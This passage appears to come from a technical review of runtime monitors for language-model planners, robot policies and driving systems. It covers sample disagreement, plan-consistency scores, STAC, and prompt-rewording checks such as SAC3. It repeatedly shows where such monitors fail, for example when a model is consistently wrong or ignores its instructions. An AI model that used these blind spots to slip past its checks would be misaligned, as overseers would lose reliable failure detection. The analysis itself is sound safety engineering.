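Dividing the entropy by its largest possible value, $\log 5\approx 1.61$, gives 0.59. The diversity is the product $0.4\times 0.8\times 0.8=0.256$. Its maximum is $0.8^5\approx 0.328$, when every action gets one vote, so the normalised diversity is 0.78.

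With five votes there are only seven ways to split them, ignoring which action is which:

| Split of the five votes | Normalised entropy | Normalised diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| 3, 2 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both scores rank the seven splits in the same order, so with five samples they work equally well for flagging individual prompts. They have the same AUROC, and any threshold on one has an equivalent on the other. The choice between them matters when a program adds or subtracts scores, as Chakraborty and colleagues do in their search for troublesome prompts. The first dissenting answer raises diversity by almost half of its range, while entropy rises more evenly.

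Neither score depends on what the actions do. Five votes to accelerate score zero, as do five votes to decelerate. Three votes to accelerate and two to decelerate score lower than three to decelerate, one to idle and one to change lanes, even though the first split is between opposite commands. Chakraborty and colleagues mark a planner as uncertain when the five samples contain more than two different actions, so their rule also misses a 3–2 split between accelerating and braking.

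Unlike entropy and diversity, the exact match rate scores each answer separately. It was lower for the lone vote to accelerate than for the votes to decelerate. Entropy and diversity describe the whole set of votes, so the score is 0.59 or 0.78 whichever of the five answers the car carries out. A monitor that can still choose among the samples should therefore use the exact match rates of the individual answers.

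### At least half the disagreement is error

Disagreement can do more than hint at a problem. When exactly one answer is right, it proves a minimum error rate.

Let $e$ be the chance that a single sample is wrong, and let $d$ be the chance that two independent samples for the same prompt differ. Two right answers can't differ, because there is only one right answer. So whenever two samples differ, at least one of them is wrong. The chance that at least one of two samples is wrong is no more than $e+e$. Therefore

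$$d\le 2e,\qquad\text{so}\qquad e\ge\frac{d}{2}$$

The same counting applies to the samples themselves. Five samples form ten pairs, and in the 3–1–1 split seven of those pairs differ, so $d=0.7$. At least half that fraction, or 35%, of the answers must be wrong, whichever action is right. If decelerating is the only right action, two of the five answers (40%) are wrong.

This lower limit on the error rate requires no answer key, simulator or knowledge of driving, but agreement gives no matching upper limit. If the correct action is to decelerate, a planner that always accelerates has $d=0$ and is wrong every time. Suppose one planner decelerates in 90% of samples and accelerates in 10%, while another does the reverse. For each planner, two samples differ 18% of the time, so it must be wrong at least 9% of the time. The first is wrong 10% of the time and the second 90%, but their disagreement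 rates are the same and can't show which is more accurate.

The proof also fails if two different answers can both be right. The robot that can pass the kitchen island on either side has $d=0.5$, but its error rate is zero as long as it follows one route at a time. In principle, putting all acceptable actions into one group restores the bound, because two acceptable answers then never count as different. However, this requires knowing which actions are acceptable, and a monitor with that information could check the action directly.

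As a compromise, a developer can define coarser groups in advance, but this has its own risks. To avoid false alarms on an open road, a developer might group decelerating and idling together as "doesn't speed up". In the highway scene, this would hide the vote to idle, even though idling leads to a collision only a little later than accelerating does.

### How far five samples go

If a planner has a 10% chance of producing an unsafe action in each sample, five samples will miss the action 59% of the time. Ten samples will miss it 35% of the time, and it takes 29 to bring the miss rate below 5%. If the chance is 1%, it takes 299 samples.

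These figures matter most for clearing a prompt in advance or judging a planner before deployment. They are less alarming when a monitor samples five answers and the car carries out one of them. The car can carry out an unsafe action only if it is among those five, and if that action is the one chosen, at least one of the other four answers will almost certainly differ from it.

Suppose the system always uses the first sample, raises an alarm if any of the other four differs, and chooses between one right and one wrong action. The results depend heavily on how common the error is:

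| Chance that each sample is wrong | If the first answer is wrong, chance of no alarm | If the first answer is right, chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 34% |
| 50% | 6% | 94% |
| 90% | 66% | 99.99% |

So the check is excellent at catching rare errors but poor at catching errors the model makes repeatedly. In the last row, it passes most of the wrong answers and flags nearly every right one. This may partly explain the inverted score in *HalluScan*, since a small model that is usually wrong in the same way would produce this pattern. More samples don't help with repeated errors, because they only give a more accurate estimate of how often the model gives each answer, and its most common answer is wrong.

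The first row also has a drawback, because a planner that is right 90% of the time would trigger a false alarm on about a third of its good decisions. A milder rule, such as following the majority of the five samples, removes most of these alarms. It picks the wrong action in 0.9% of cases when each sample is wrong 10% of the time, but in 99.1% when each is wrong 90% of the time.

### Checking descriptions of traffic

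A planner needs a description of the road before it can choose an action. *LLMs Can Check Their Own Results to Mitigate Hallucinations* (Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2024) applied SelfCheckGPT to that step, using 1,840 photographs from cars in the United States and Sweden. GPT-4o and the open model LLaVA each described every photograph five times in short sentences such as "There are cars." Either GPT-4o or the text-only Llama 3 then judged whether the other four descriptions supported each sentence of the first.

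A description could fail by inventing a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, or by leaving out one that was there. The table gives the share of first descriptions that the check flagged, before any correction. The figures for acceptable descriptions follow from the recall the paper reports.

| Describer and checker | Flagged: something invented | Flagged: nothing invented | Flagged: something left out | Flagged: nothing left out |
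|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, Llama 3 | 0% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o, Llama 3 | 0% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| LLaVA, GPT-4o | 29.9% | 19.9% | 19.6% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o | 8.5% | 6.0% | 5.9% | 6.2% |

In tests by Mahawatta Dona and colleagues, the method flagged none of the descriptions that contained an invention when Llama 3 was the checker. With GPT-4o as the checker, it flagged more, but it flagged good descriptions almost as often as bad ones. These results are less encouraging than the team's conclusion that the method can filter out hallucinations but misses some.

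The method detects omissions poorly because it checks only the sentences in a description, and a pedestrian the model overlooked has no sentence to check. The researchers also deleted poorly supported sentences and checked the shortened descriptions. This check flagged 38% of LLaVA's incomplete descriptions and 12% of its complete ones, the best result in the study. However, deleting a sentence about a real pedestrian makes a description incomplete, so the deletions may have caused some of the omissions that the check then flagged.

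The group's follow-up reached similar numbers. Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025), in *BetterCheck*, had three models describe 500 American street scenes three times each and check their own sentences. GPT-4o flagged 41% of its wrong sentences and 9% of its right ones. That is a real difference, but more than 99% of its sentences were right to begin with, so only about one flag in fifty pointed to an error. LLaVA flagged 25% of its wrong sentences and 11% of its right ones. (The paper's figures for the third model, MiniCPM-V, are identical to those from a different test in the same paper, so they look like a copying mistake.)

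Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026) found the opposite problem when they repeated the test in *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*. They used 1,000 daytime photographs from Boston, with LLaVA as the describer and GPT-4o as the checker. The check flagged 305 of 310 faulty answers, but it also flagged 633 of 690 correct ones. Its success rates on faulty and correct answers averaged 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. The standard for a correct answer must have been fairly loose, because elsewhere in the same paper only 7.8% of LLaVA's answers matched the human labels perfectly.

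The reversal likely comes from a change in what the checker compared. In 2024 it checked one sentence at a time, and almost any description of a street supports "There are cars." In 2026 most answers were lists with one entry for each object, such as "car, car, traffic light red", and the checker checked each list as a whole. If one sample lists five parked cars and the next lists four, the lists differ even though both may be good enough for driving. A planner's multi-step plan is also a list, and two good plans can differ in many more places than two counts of parked cars.

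## How are whole plans compared when several are acceptable?

Two driving commands either match or differ, but two plans of five or ten steps can match in part. Two safe plans can have almost no steps in common, and a plan can differ from a safe one only in a single step that could hurt someone. A check that only counts differences will flag the first pair as unsafe and miss the danger in the second.

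Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that plans are hard to compare because it is unclear what counts as "the same". Two sentences are equivalent if they have the same meaning, but whether two actions are equivalent also depends on their consequences for the task. A program can compare plans by their wording, actions, order of actions or outcome, and these comparisons often give different answers.

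### Four plans for a jammed shredder

Suppose a household robot has to clear a jammed paper shredder that is still switched on, and a language model produces four plans (invented for illustration):

| Plan | Steps |
|---|---|
| Switch off first | Switch off the shredder, open the lid, remove the paper, close the lid, switch on the shredder |
| Unplug first | Unplug the shredder, open the lid, remove the paper, close the lid, plug in the shredder |
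| Switch off late | Open the lid, remove the paper, switch off the shredder, close the lid, switch on the shredder |
| Wrong switch | Switch off the lamp, open the lid, remove the paper, close the lid, switch on the lamp |

The top two plans are safe. In the other two, the robot reaches into a machine that may start at any moment. A comparison of wording would put the wrong-switch plan closest to the switch-off-first plan, because they differ by only two words.

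*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) defines several measures that ignore wording. Each one compares a reference run with extra runs of the same task and averages the results. Four of them reduce every action to its type, which for a software agent is the tool it calls and for this robot would be the verb. Here is how they work on the two safe plans.

First-action consistency is the share of extra runs that begin with the same type of action as the reference. One plan begins by switching off and the other by unplugging, so the score is 0.

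Action-set consistency divides the number of action types that the plans share by the number that appear in either. Order and repetition don't matter. The plans share opening, removing and closing, and they contain seven types between them:

$$\frac{|S_1\cap S_2|}{|S_1\cup S_2|}=\frac{3}{7}\approx 0.43$$

Action-distribution consistency compares how often each action type occurs in two plans. It equals 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between two sets of frequencies that is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Two fifths of each plan's actions are of types that the other plan lacks, and the remaining types occur equally often in both. The divergence is therefore 0.4 and the score is 0.6.

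Action-edit consistency takes order into account. It counts the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into the other, then divides by the length of the longer sequence. Two replacements turn switching off and on into unplugging and plugging in, so the score is

$$1-\frac{2}{5}=0.6$$

The two remaining measures compare how runs end. Final-message agreement applies a contradiction classifier to the agent's closing messages. It would find no difference among the four shredder plans if they all ended with "The jam is cleared". Judged trajectory equivalence uses a separate language model to compare each complete extra run with the reference run and classify whether both reached the same outcome. The score is the share of extra runs classified as equivalent.

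Compared with the plan that switches the shredder off first, the other three score as follows:

| Plan | Safe? | First action | Action set | Action distribution | Action edit | Same net outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplug first | Yes | 0 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Switch off late | No | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Wrong switch | No | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The safe alternative scores no higher than either dangerous plan on any of the four action measures. Only the first-action and edit scores change when the robot switches off too late, and on both, this fatal plan scores the same as the harmless one that uses the plug. The wrong-switch plan gets perfect scores because the action types leave out which object the robot acts on. Including the object would lower its edit score to 0.6, the same as the safe alternative's.

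Judging the outcome handles the unplugging plan correctly. However, the judge's instructions in Bouchard and Chauhan's study include "Judge the NET final effect, not process identity", and a judge that followed them exactly would also accept the dangerous plans, because every plan ends with the paper out, the lid closed and the shredder on. The rule makes sense for customer service, where an agent can usually correct a wrong booking before it matters. A judge of robot plans would also have to consider what could happen during execution.

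### Three extra runs per task

Bouchard and Chauhan tested the measures on software agents that call tools over several turns, not on robots. They used 200 tasks from BFCL-v4, a benchmark for calling software functions, and 278 retail, airline and telecom customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer. To pass an airline task, the agent must leave the customer database in exactly the right final state and give the customer any required information, so several routes can count as correct.

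The five models were GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-7B from 2024, gpt-oss-20b from 2025, and the more recent Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3. None is among the strongest models of 2026. Each model attempted every task once at temperature 0 and three times at 0.7. The researchers measured how well each score predicted whether the temperature-0 run succeeded.

Five models and four datasets make 20 combinations. The table gives the AUROC for each family of scores:

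| Family | Scores in the family | Extra runs | Average of the best scores | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action consistency | 4 | 3 | 0.705 | 0.849 |
| Model's assessment of its own run | 2 | 0 | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Judged equivalence | 1 | 3 | 0.686 | 0.868 |
| Token probabilities | 12 | 0 | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| Final-message agreement | 1 | 3 | 0.603 | 0.832 |

The averages favor families with more scores, because Bouchard and Chauhan used the best-performing score in each family for each of the 20 combinations. A developer can't know which score that will be without labelled runs. If the developer chose action-set consistency in advance and used it everywhere, the average of the published figures would be about 0.66 instead of 0.705. Judged equivalence is a single score, so its average of 0.686 involves no such choice. It therefore beats action-set consistency on a fair comparison, even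 though the table ranks its family lower.

Counting the turns in a run predicts failure nearly as well as judged equivalence, and it requires no extra runs and no judge. Failed runs tend to be longer, and Bouchard and Chauhan found that the number of turns gave an average AUROC of about 0.66 over the 15 combinations from τ²-bench, compared with 0.68 for judged equivalence and about 0.64 for action-set consistency. The study did not test whether agreement adds anything once the length is known. Length may mean something different for a planner that writes its whole plan before acting, since much of the extra length in a failed run may come from retries.

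The individual results are uncertain. The 95% interval typically extends about 0.10 either side of the estimate in 12 of the 20 combinations, and about 0.17 in the other eight, which have fewer than 20 successes or fewer than 20 failures. On the airline tasks, the best consistency score beat the best self-assessment for all five models, but the difference was clearly above zero only for Qwen3.5-9B. For that model, judged equivalence reached 0.868 and the model's assessment of its own runs reached 0.430.

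The judge was fairly accurate. Bouchard and Chauhan checked it on 1,365 pairs of retail and airline runs in which at least one run had reached the correct database state. When it labelled two runs equivalent, it was right 88% of the time, and it identified 93% of the equivalent pairs. Replacing it with a larger model changed the airline AUROC by at most 0.062.

The simulated customer is a less obvious source of error because it starts afresh in every run. Two runs can differ because the customer mentioned things in a different order, even if the agent would have behaved identically in the same conversation. A similar problem would arise with a robot if someone moved a chair between two attempts.

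### Scores below 0.5

In some combinations, more agreement went with more failure. Judged equivalence had an AUROC of 0.342 for GPT-4o mini on the telecom tasks, where the agent succeeded only 11% of the time. Action-set consistency fell to 0.22 for Qwen2.5-7B on the airline tasks, give or take about 0.19. For gpt-oss-20b on BFCL-v4, the direction depended on the measure, with 0.69 for the set of actions but 0.29 for their order. (That model succeeded on only 10 of the 200 tasks, so these two figures are rough.)

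Comparing the runs in pairs helps explain the reversals. Across τ²-bench, the judge considered 95% of pairs equivalent when both runs succeeded, 22% when one succeeded and the other failed, and 40% when both failed. At these rates, a weak model that succeeds in its reference run and then fails in all three extra runs has an expected score of 0.22. If it fails all four times, its expected score is 0.40, so its successful reference run would look more suspect than a failed one.

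In four attempts at each of the 50 airline tasks, Qwen2.5-7B solved only one task every time and never solved 31. Its action sequences were about as similar on the tasks it never solved (edit consistency 0.50) as on those it sometimes solved (0.46). As with single answers, agreement is useful mainly when the planner succeeds fairly often.

### Sampling only the next action

Resampling only the next decision is faster than repeating a whole run. A driving planner does this when it chooses one command by vote. Bouchard and Chauhan tried resampling single decisions with GPT-4o mini on the airline tasks. They kept each recorded conversation fixed, asked the model five times for its next action at each of 647 decision points, and never carried out the new actions.

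The samples chose the same action as the recorded run 92% of the time on average, yet the best score from this test predicted success with an AUROC of only 0.588. For the same model and tasks, the best score from complete runs was 0.647. The difference is in the expected direction, since sampling an action without carrying it out can't reveal problems that appear later in the run. But only 12 of the 50 tasks succeeded, and even 0.647 isn't clearly better than guessing.

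### Why good confidence in each step isn't enough

Another way to score a plan is to estimate a confidence for each step and multiply them. The confidences must at least be calibrated, so that, for example, 80% of the steps given a confidence of 80% succeed. Lin and colleagues show that the product can still be wrong even when the confidences at every step are perfectly calibrated.

Their proof uses a coin toss, but an example with two keys also works. A robot picks one of two keys at random and has to open two doors with it. If both doors take the same key, each door opens half the time and they always open together, so the plan succeeds half the time. If the doors take different keys, each door still opens half the time, but the robot can never open both, so the plan always fails.

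A confidence of 50% per door is perfectly calibrated in both buildings, and the product is 25% in both. The true success rates are 50% and 0. For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the missing information is the correlation $\rho$ between their successes:

$$P(\text{both succeed})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

With both rates at 0.5, a correlation of 1 gives 0.5 and a correlation of −1 gives 0.

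Longer plans leave more room for error. If a plan has 20 independent steps that each succeed 95% of the time, the whole plan succeeds 36% of the time. If the steps are not independent, the plan's success rate could be anywhere from 0%, when exactly one step fails in every run, to 95%, when all the failures fall in the same runs.

Lin and colleagues measured this dependence in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. For both models they tested, a step was more likely to succeed if all the earlier steps had succeeded. Multiplying the step success rates therefore underestimated the success rate of plans longer than a few steps. On a robot, this would cause more false alarms.

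The calculation also assumes that a failed step ruins the plan, although a robot that drops a spoon can usually pick it up again. One solution is to count a step as successful only if the task can still succeed afterwards. This removes the contradiction in the key example, because picking up a key that fits only one door already counts as a failure. But labelling steps this way requires knowing whether the rest of the plan can work, which is what the confidence was supposed to estimate.

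It is better to compare an agent's confidence in the whole task directly with the outcomes of finished runs, separately for early and late steps. When Lin and colleagues did this with four models in runs of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Pooling all the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the runs.

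### A run that can't be repeated

Bouchard and Chauhan could repeat their tasks because a program can restore a customer database to its original state. A program can't undo a robot's spill of coffee beans or let a car repeat the same second of driving, so for physical systems the extra samples have to be plans that haven't been carried out or runs in a simulator.

Plans are easier to produce than simulated runs, but they show only the actions the model proposes. If every plan depends on a cup that isn't there, comparing the plans won't reveal that the cup is missing. Simulated runs can show the consequences of actions, but they all share the simulator's mistakes. The simulator in the household tests doesn't model heat, for example, so none of its runs would show a fire.

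Some recent monitors use a learned model, rather than a hand-built simulator, to predict what an action will do. *ReAP* (2026) describes one that learns to recognise signs of failure in images, then predicts how a robot's proposed actions would change those signs, so it can estimate the risk before the robot moves. Such a monitor could also measure how much the predicted outcomes differ from one another.

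When a robot replans continually, a monitor can also compare plans without repeat runs of the planner. Each new plan covers some of the same moments as the previous one, so the monitor can check whether the two agree about those moments.

### Comparing a robot's plan with its previous one

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, developed this idea for policies, the neural networks that turn a robot's camera images into movements. Such a policy predicts a sequence of $h$ movements. The robot carries out the first $k$, takes new images and predicts again, so two successive predictions overlap for $h-k$ movements.

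Suppose the old plan puts the robot's hand 10 and then 12 centimetres left of centre at two future moments. If the new plan puts the hand 9 and then 12 centimetres left of centre at the same moments, the average difference is half a centimetre. If it puts the hand 8 and then 10 centimetres right of centre, the average difference is 20 centimetres. In the second case, the policy has changed its route, and a robot that keeps switching routes may hit the obstacle it was trying to avoid.

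A single change of route can be harmless, however, because either side may be acceptable and the policy chooses partly at random. Agia and colleagues therefore draw a batch of predictions each time and compare the two batches as distributions. If half the predictions go left and half go right both before and after the update, the distance between the distributions is close to zero. Ordinary variety among good routes then raises no alarm. Their score, called STAC (statistical temporal action consistency), adds up the distances over the run:

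$$\text{STAC}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}D(\text{old}_i,\text{new}_i)$$

Here $n$ is the number of updates so far, and $D$ is the estimated distance between the old and new predictions at each update, for the moments they share. Because the score is a sum, it can detect constant small jitter as well as one large jump. The alarm threshold is set using successful runs, so that about 95% of them stay below it.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains why this should work by likening such a policy to an internal simulation of how the robot's actions change its surroundings. If events match the policy's predictions, there is little reason for the next plan to differ from the last.

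Agia and colleagues tested STAC on small policies trained on human demonstrations, not on language models. In a simulation where two robots close a box, STAC flagged 99% of the failures and 6% of the successes. A check that measured only how widely the predictions spread at a single moment caught 26% of the failures. On a real robot pushing a chair, STAC caught 8 of 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs.

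Most of the failures in the box test were erratic. In further simulations, the researchers produced failures in which the policy consistently did the wrong thing, and STAC detected only 44% of them. Adding a vision-language model that analyzed a video of the run raised this to 93%, but it also raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points.

### Mixed results on newer robot models

The method has had less consistent results on vision-language-action models. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) compared it with a simpler version that draws one prediction at each update. This version measures the average difference between successive plans for the position of the robot's hand, divides it by the hand's speed, and smooths the result over time so that a single change of plan doesn't trigger an alarm. They tested both methods on two models, X-VLA and π0.5, in six real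 tasks such as stacking blocks and in a large simulated benchmark.

The figures below are averages of the area under the precision-recall curve, so they are comparable within a row but not between rows:

| Model and setting | STAC, 32 predictions per update | Simpler version, 1 prediction per update |
|---|---|---|
| X-VLA, real tasks | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| π0.5, real tasks | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| X-VLA, simulation | 1.00 | 0.96 |
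| π0.5, simulation | 0.45 | 0.75 |

STAC was almost perfect for X-VLA in simulation but poor for the same model on real tasks, so a good result in a simulator is weak evidence of how well the method will work on a physical robot. The single-prediction version performed more steadily, perhaps because it compares a new plan only with the one the robot was following, not with alternatives it never tried. It still misses consistent failures, such as a robot stopping halfway or ignoring its instructions.

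*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also compares successive plans, but it feeds the differences between them and the size of the movements into a small classifier trained on successful and failed runs. In a test with π0.5 in simulated kitchens, on tasks that were new to the classifier, the overlap between successive plans gave an AUROC of 0.705 in the first quarter of the run, against 0.682 for fresh samples drawn at one moment. Drawing extra samples therefore gave no advantage for this robot model.

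The same classifier did much worse on a real humanoid robot without further training. It correctly judged 11 of 24 attempts to pick up a pear or a milk carton, slightly fewer than the 12 expected from a coin toss. A single-prediction version of STAC was right once. None of the three detectors tested was reliable, though Huang and colleagues present the result as successful transfer because ActProbe beat the other two.

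Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P^2*, report the least favourable results for comparing plans over time. They tested π0.5 on 600 simulated runs and 120 runs with a real robot arm. The simulation figures below are AUROCs for telling failed runs from successful ones. The figures for the real arm measure how well each method told the moments after a failure from all other moments:

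| Method | What it uses | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | Successive predictions | 0.477 | 0.45 |
| Action entropy | Spread of predictions at one moment | 0.793 | 0.57 |
| Progress probe | The model's internal activations | 0.909 | 0.78 |

Here the spread of predictions at one moment worked better than the comparison over time. Agia and colleagues had found the opposite with their smaller policies. Which method works better therefore depends on the robot model, and a developer would have to test both on labelled runs from the actual robot.

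The progress probe is a simple formula that estimates from the model's activations how much of the task remains. It signals a failure when the robot falls too far behind the usual schedule, so it can detect a robot that acts consistently but makes no progress, which a comparison of successive plans would miss. However, it needs white-box access, and it also misses some failures. When the task was to pour coffee beans into a bowl without spilling any, its AUROC on the real arm was 0.26. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a few spilled beans may be too small in the camera image to change the activations much.

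## What does changing the prompt reveal that repeating it does not?

Repeated samples come from the same prompt, so they can all share an error caused by its wording. A language model computes its probabilities from the exact text it receives, including the order of the details. *Towards Order Fairness* (2026) explains that moving a detail changes the attention weights, which determine how strongly each part of the text influences the answer. If one phrasing puts 99% of the probability on a wrong answer, all five of five samples will give that answer 95% of the time, without showing that another phrasing would have produced a different one.

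*Consider, Then Choose* (Huang, Teng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Luna, a commercial model from 2026, on choosing from lists of options without writing out any reasoning. The model gave the same answer when sent the same request again, so a check based on repetition would have found no disagreement. But shuffling the options changed 18.7% of its answers on a set of questions with four or five options each, about as many options as the highway planner has actions.

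Shuffling can also reveal uncertainty that a model's probabilities don't show. The same team asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, about each of 20 options separately to measure its confidence without a list. Shuffling the list changed more than a third of the model's answers when its best option had less than 80% of the probability in that test, and 7% when the best option had at least 99.9%. Yet when the model was given the full list, its average probability for its chosen option stayed between 93% and 99.5% throughout.

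### SAC3 and the number 3691

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, used rewording to detect hallucinations. In their example, GPT-3.5 wrongly answered no to "Is 3691 a prime number?" When they repeated the question, it answered no again, though it gave different false factors. When they asked "Is the number 3691 prime?" or "Can 3691 only be divided by 1 and 3691?", it correctly answered yes.

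The method first has a model write ten questions meant to be equivalent to the original. The model then checks each one, and the program drops those that are not equivalent. The model under test answers each remaining question once, and a language model compares every new question and answer with the original pair. The comparison includes the questions because opposite answers can make the same claim, as with "no" to "Is 3691 prime?" and "yes" to "Does 3691 have other factors?"

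If $C_j$ is 0 when pair $j$ agrees with the original and 1 when it doesn't, the score for $k$ reworded questions is

$$Z=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}C_j$$

In the example, the answers to all three printed rewordings of the prompt contradict the original "no", so the score is 1. Repeating the original prompt gives a score of 0 because the answers agree with that "no".

The table compares ten repeated samples with ten reworded questions on GPT-3.5, by AUROC:

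| Test | Repeated question | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 0.659 | 0.994 |
| US senators and their universities | 0.561 | 0.997 |
| HotpotQA (general knowledge) | 0.742 | 0.813 |
| Natural Questions (general knowledge) | 0.705 | 0.772 |

The scores in the top two rows are too high to be a fair guide. Every number in the first test was prime, and the researchers supplied the answers to be checked, with "yes" as the right answer and "no" as the wrong one. A model that could not do arithmetic would have produced a perfect AUROC by answering "yes" to every reworded question. The senator test has the same weakness, because "no" is always correct. In the general-knowledge tests, which used answers that GPT-3.5 had written itself, rewording added about 0.07.

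Most of the gain came from the first five rewordings. The full method also asks a second model the questions. Zhang and colleagues tested the method only on question answering.

### Chance or wording?

If five phrasings produce conflicting actions, the phrasing may be the cause, or the ordinary randomness of sampling may be. Suppose a tester uses $K$ phrasings, and $p_k$ is the planner's set of action probabilities under phrasing $k$, with average $\bar p$. The entropy of the mixed answers splits exactly into two parts:

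$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k)+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}D_{\text{KL}}(p_k\,\|\,\bar p)$$

The first part is the disagreement among answers to the same phrasing, which repetition also measures. The second part, which only changing the prompt can reveal, is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far each phrasing's probabilities are from the average across phrasings.

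A planner that always brakes under one phrasing and always accelerates under another has a total entropy of 0.69, all of it due to the wording. A planner that picks between braking and accelerating at random under both phrasings has the same total entropy, but it is all due to chance. The tester can't tell these planners apart from one sample per phrasing, and has to draw several per phrasing or turn the randomness off.

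In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) turned off random sampling and put reworded questions to 13 models. On one set of factual questions, GPT-4.1 (2025) got 38.3% right in the original wording and 38.4% right by majority vote across all the wordings. Yet on 29.7% of the questions, the wording affected whether it answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined to answer. The gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Some paraphrases may have changed the meaning, since human annotators judged only 92 to 98% of those they checked to be equivalent, but the conclusions held under a stricter filter.

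### A novel on the end table

The same cancelling can hide problems in tests of agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured robustness to wording as the success rate on reworded instructions divided by the success rate on the originals, capped at 1. An agent gets a perfect score if rewording makes it fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed. Even on this lenient measure, many of the 15 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were sensitive to wording, though the newest were generally a little better. Most of the models handled tool failures and reordered data fields well. The tests covered customer service and general assistant tasks, not vehicles.

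Tests closer to robotics show larger effects. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests reworded instructions for the simulated household tasks in ALFWorld. Success rates fell by 21 to 52% relative to the original instructions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on these tasks fell from 95.8% to 61.8%. Mistral Small 3, a larger model without that training, fell from 80.7% to 63.8%.

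Synonyms, such as "put a novel in the end table" for "put a book in sidetable", caused most of the drop in performance. The trained 7-billion-parameter models could match nearly 80% of the synonyms to the right objects when given a complete list. In the simulated house, where they discovered objects one at a time, they typically completed fewer than 20% of the tasks with synonyms. They often found the book but did not pick it up. Repeating the "novel" instruction could produce the same failure every time, and only a comparison with the "book" instruction would show that the word was responsible.

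Robot policies can be even more sensitive to wording. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found that π0.5 turned on a simulated stove in every trial after "switch on the stove" but in only 2% of trials after "switch on the hot plate". They also had to check that each rewording still referred to just one object in the scene, since "bottle", for example, could describe two objects on a table. Of the 23 sets of phrases that had made a significant difference to π0.5's behavior, they discarded eight for this reason.

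These studies measure how much success depends on wording, but they don't test whether disagreement between outputs from different wordings predicts which attempts will fail. They therefore report no result for planners comparable to SAC3's AUROC.

### Steady because it isn't listening

A planner that ignores its instructions will pass any paraphrase test. In *Colosseum V2* (2026), rewording the instructions changed the success rate of ACT, a robot policy, by less than 1% on average. But ACT also did about as well with instructions for a different task or with random English words. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) likewise found that several robot models seemed robust to wording because they tended to ignore the instructions completely.

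The same problem appears in models that answer questions about driving. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tested six small open vision-language models, including Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3 8B. The models were highly consistent across paraphrases but performed close to chance on negated questions. They also responded weakly when the researchers added fog, rain or snow to an otherwise identical scene.

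A useful test therefore also needs changes that should alter the answer, with their results scored separately. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), a robot model called Cosmos Policy ranked second on a broad, mostly visual robustness test but fifth on paraphrased instructions, a difference that a combined score would have hidden.

### Two kinds of change on the highway

In the highway scene, the planner's car is 9.70 metres behind a slower car and should decelerate. A wording perturbation changes the phrasing, the order of the details or the worked examples. The planner still has the same facts about the road, so a sound decision should stay the same. An information perturbation removes a sensor reading or adds noise to it. The planner then has different evidence about the same road, so a different action may be right.

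| Change to the prompt | What the planner can still work out | Sound action |
|---|---|---|
| List the cars in another order | Everything | Decelerate |
| Leave out the worked examples | Everything | Decelerate |
| Leave out the lane details | Which cars share its lane, from their coordinates | Decelerate |
| Add small errors to every reading | The gap and closing speed, roughly | Decelerate |
| Leave out the speeds | The gap, but not whether it is closing | Decelerate as a precaution |
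| Leave out the positions and lane details | Almost nothing about where the other cars are | Hand over to a simpler, trusted controller or a person |

Deleting a detail from the prompt doesn't always remove information. The lane details can be deleted because each position includes a sideways coordinate, which is 8.00 for both cars. The positions can be deleted if the lane details stay, because the lane details include each car's distance along the lane.

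Noise can also be too small to change the correct action. Chakraborty and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each reading. In their printed example of this scene with noise, the gap is 9.51 metres when calculated from the coordinates and 10.02 metres from the distances along the lane. Even if the gap and the closing speed were both wrong by three standard deviations in the dangerous direction, the time to collision would be 1.4 seconds instead of 1.8. Braking is correct in both cases, so in this scene a change of action under noise is as suspect as one under reordering.

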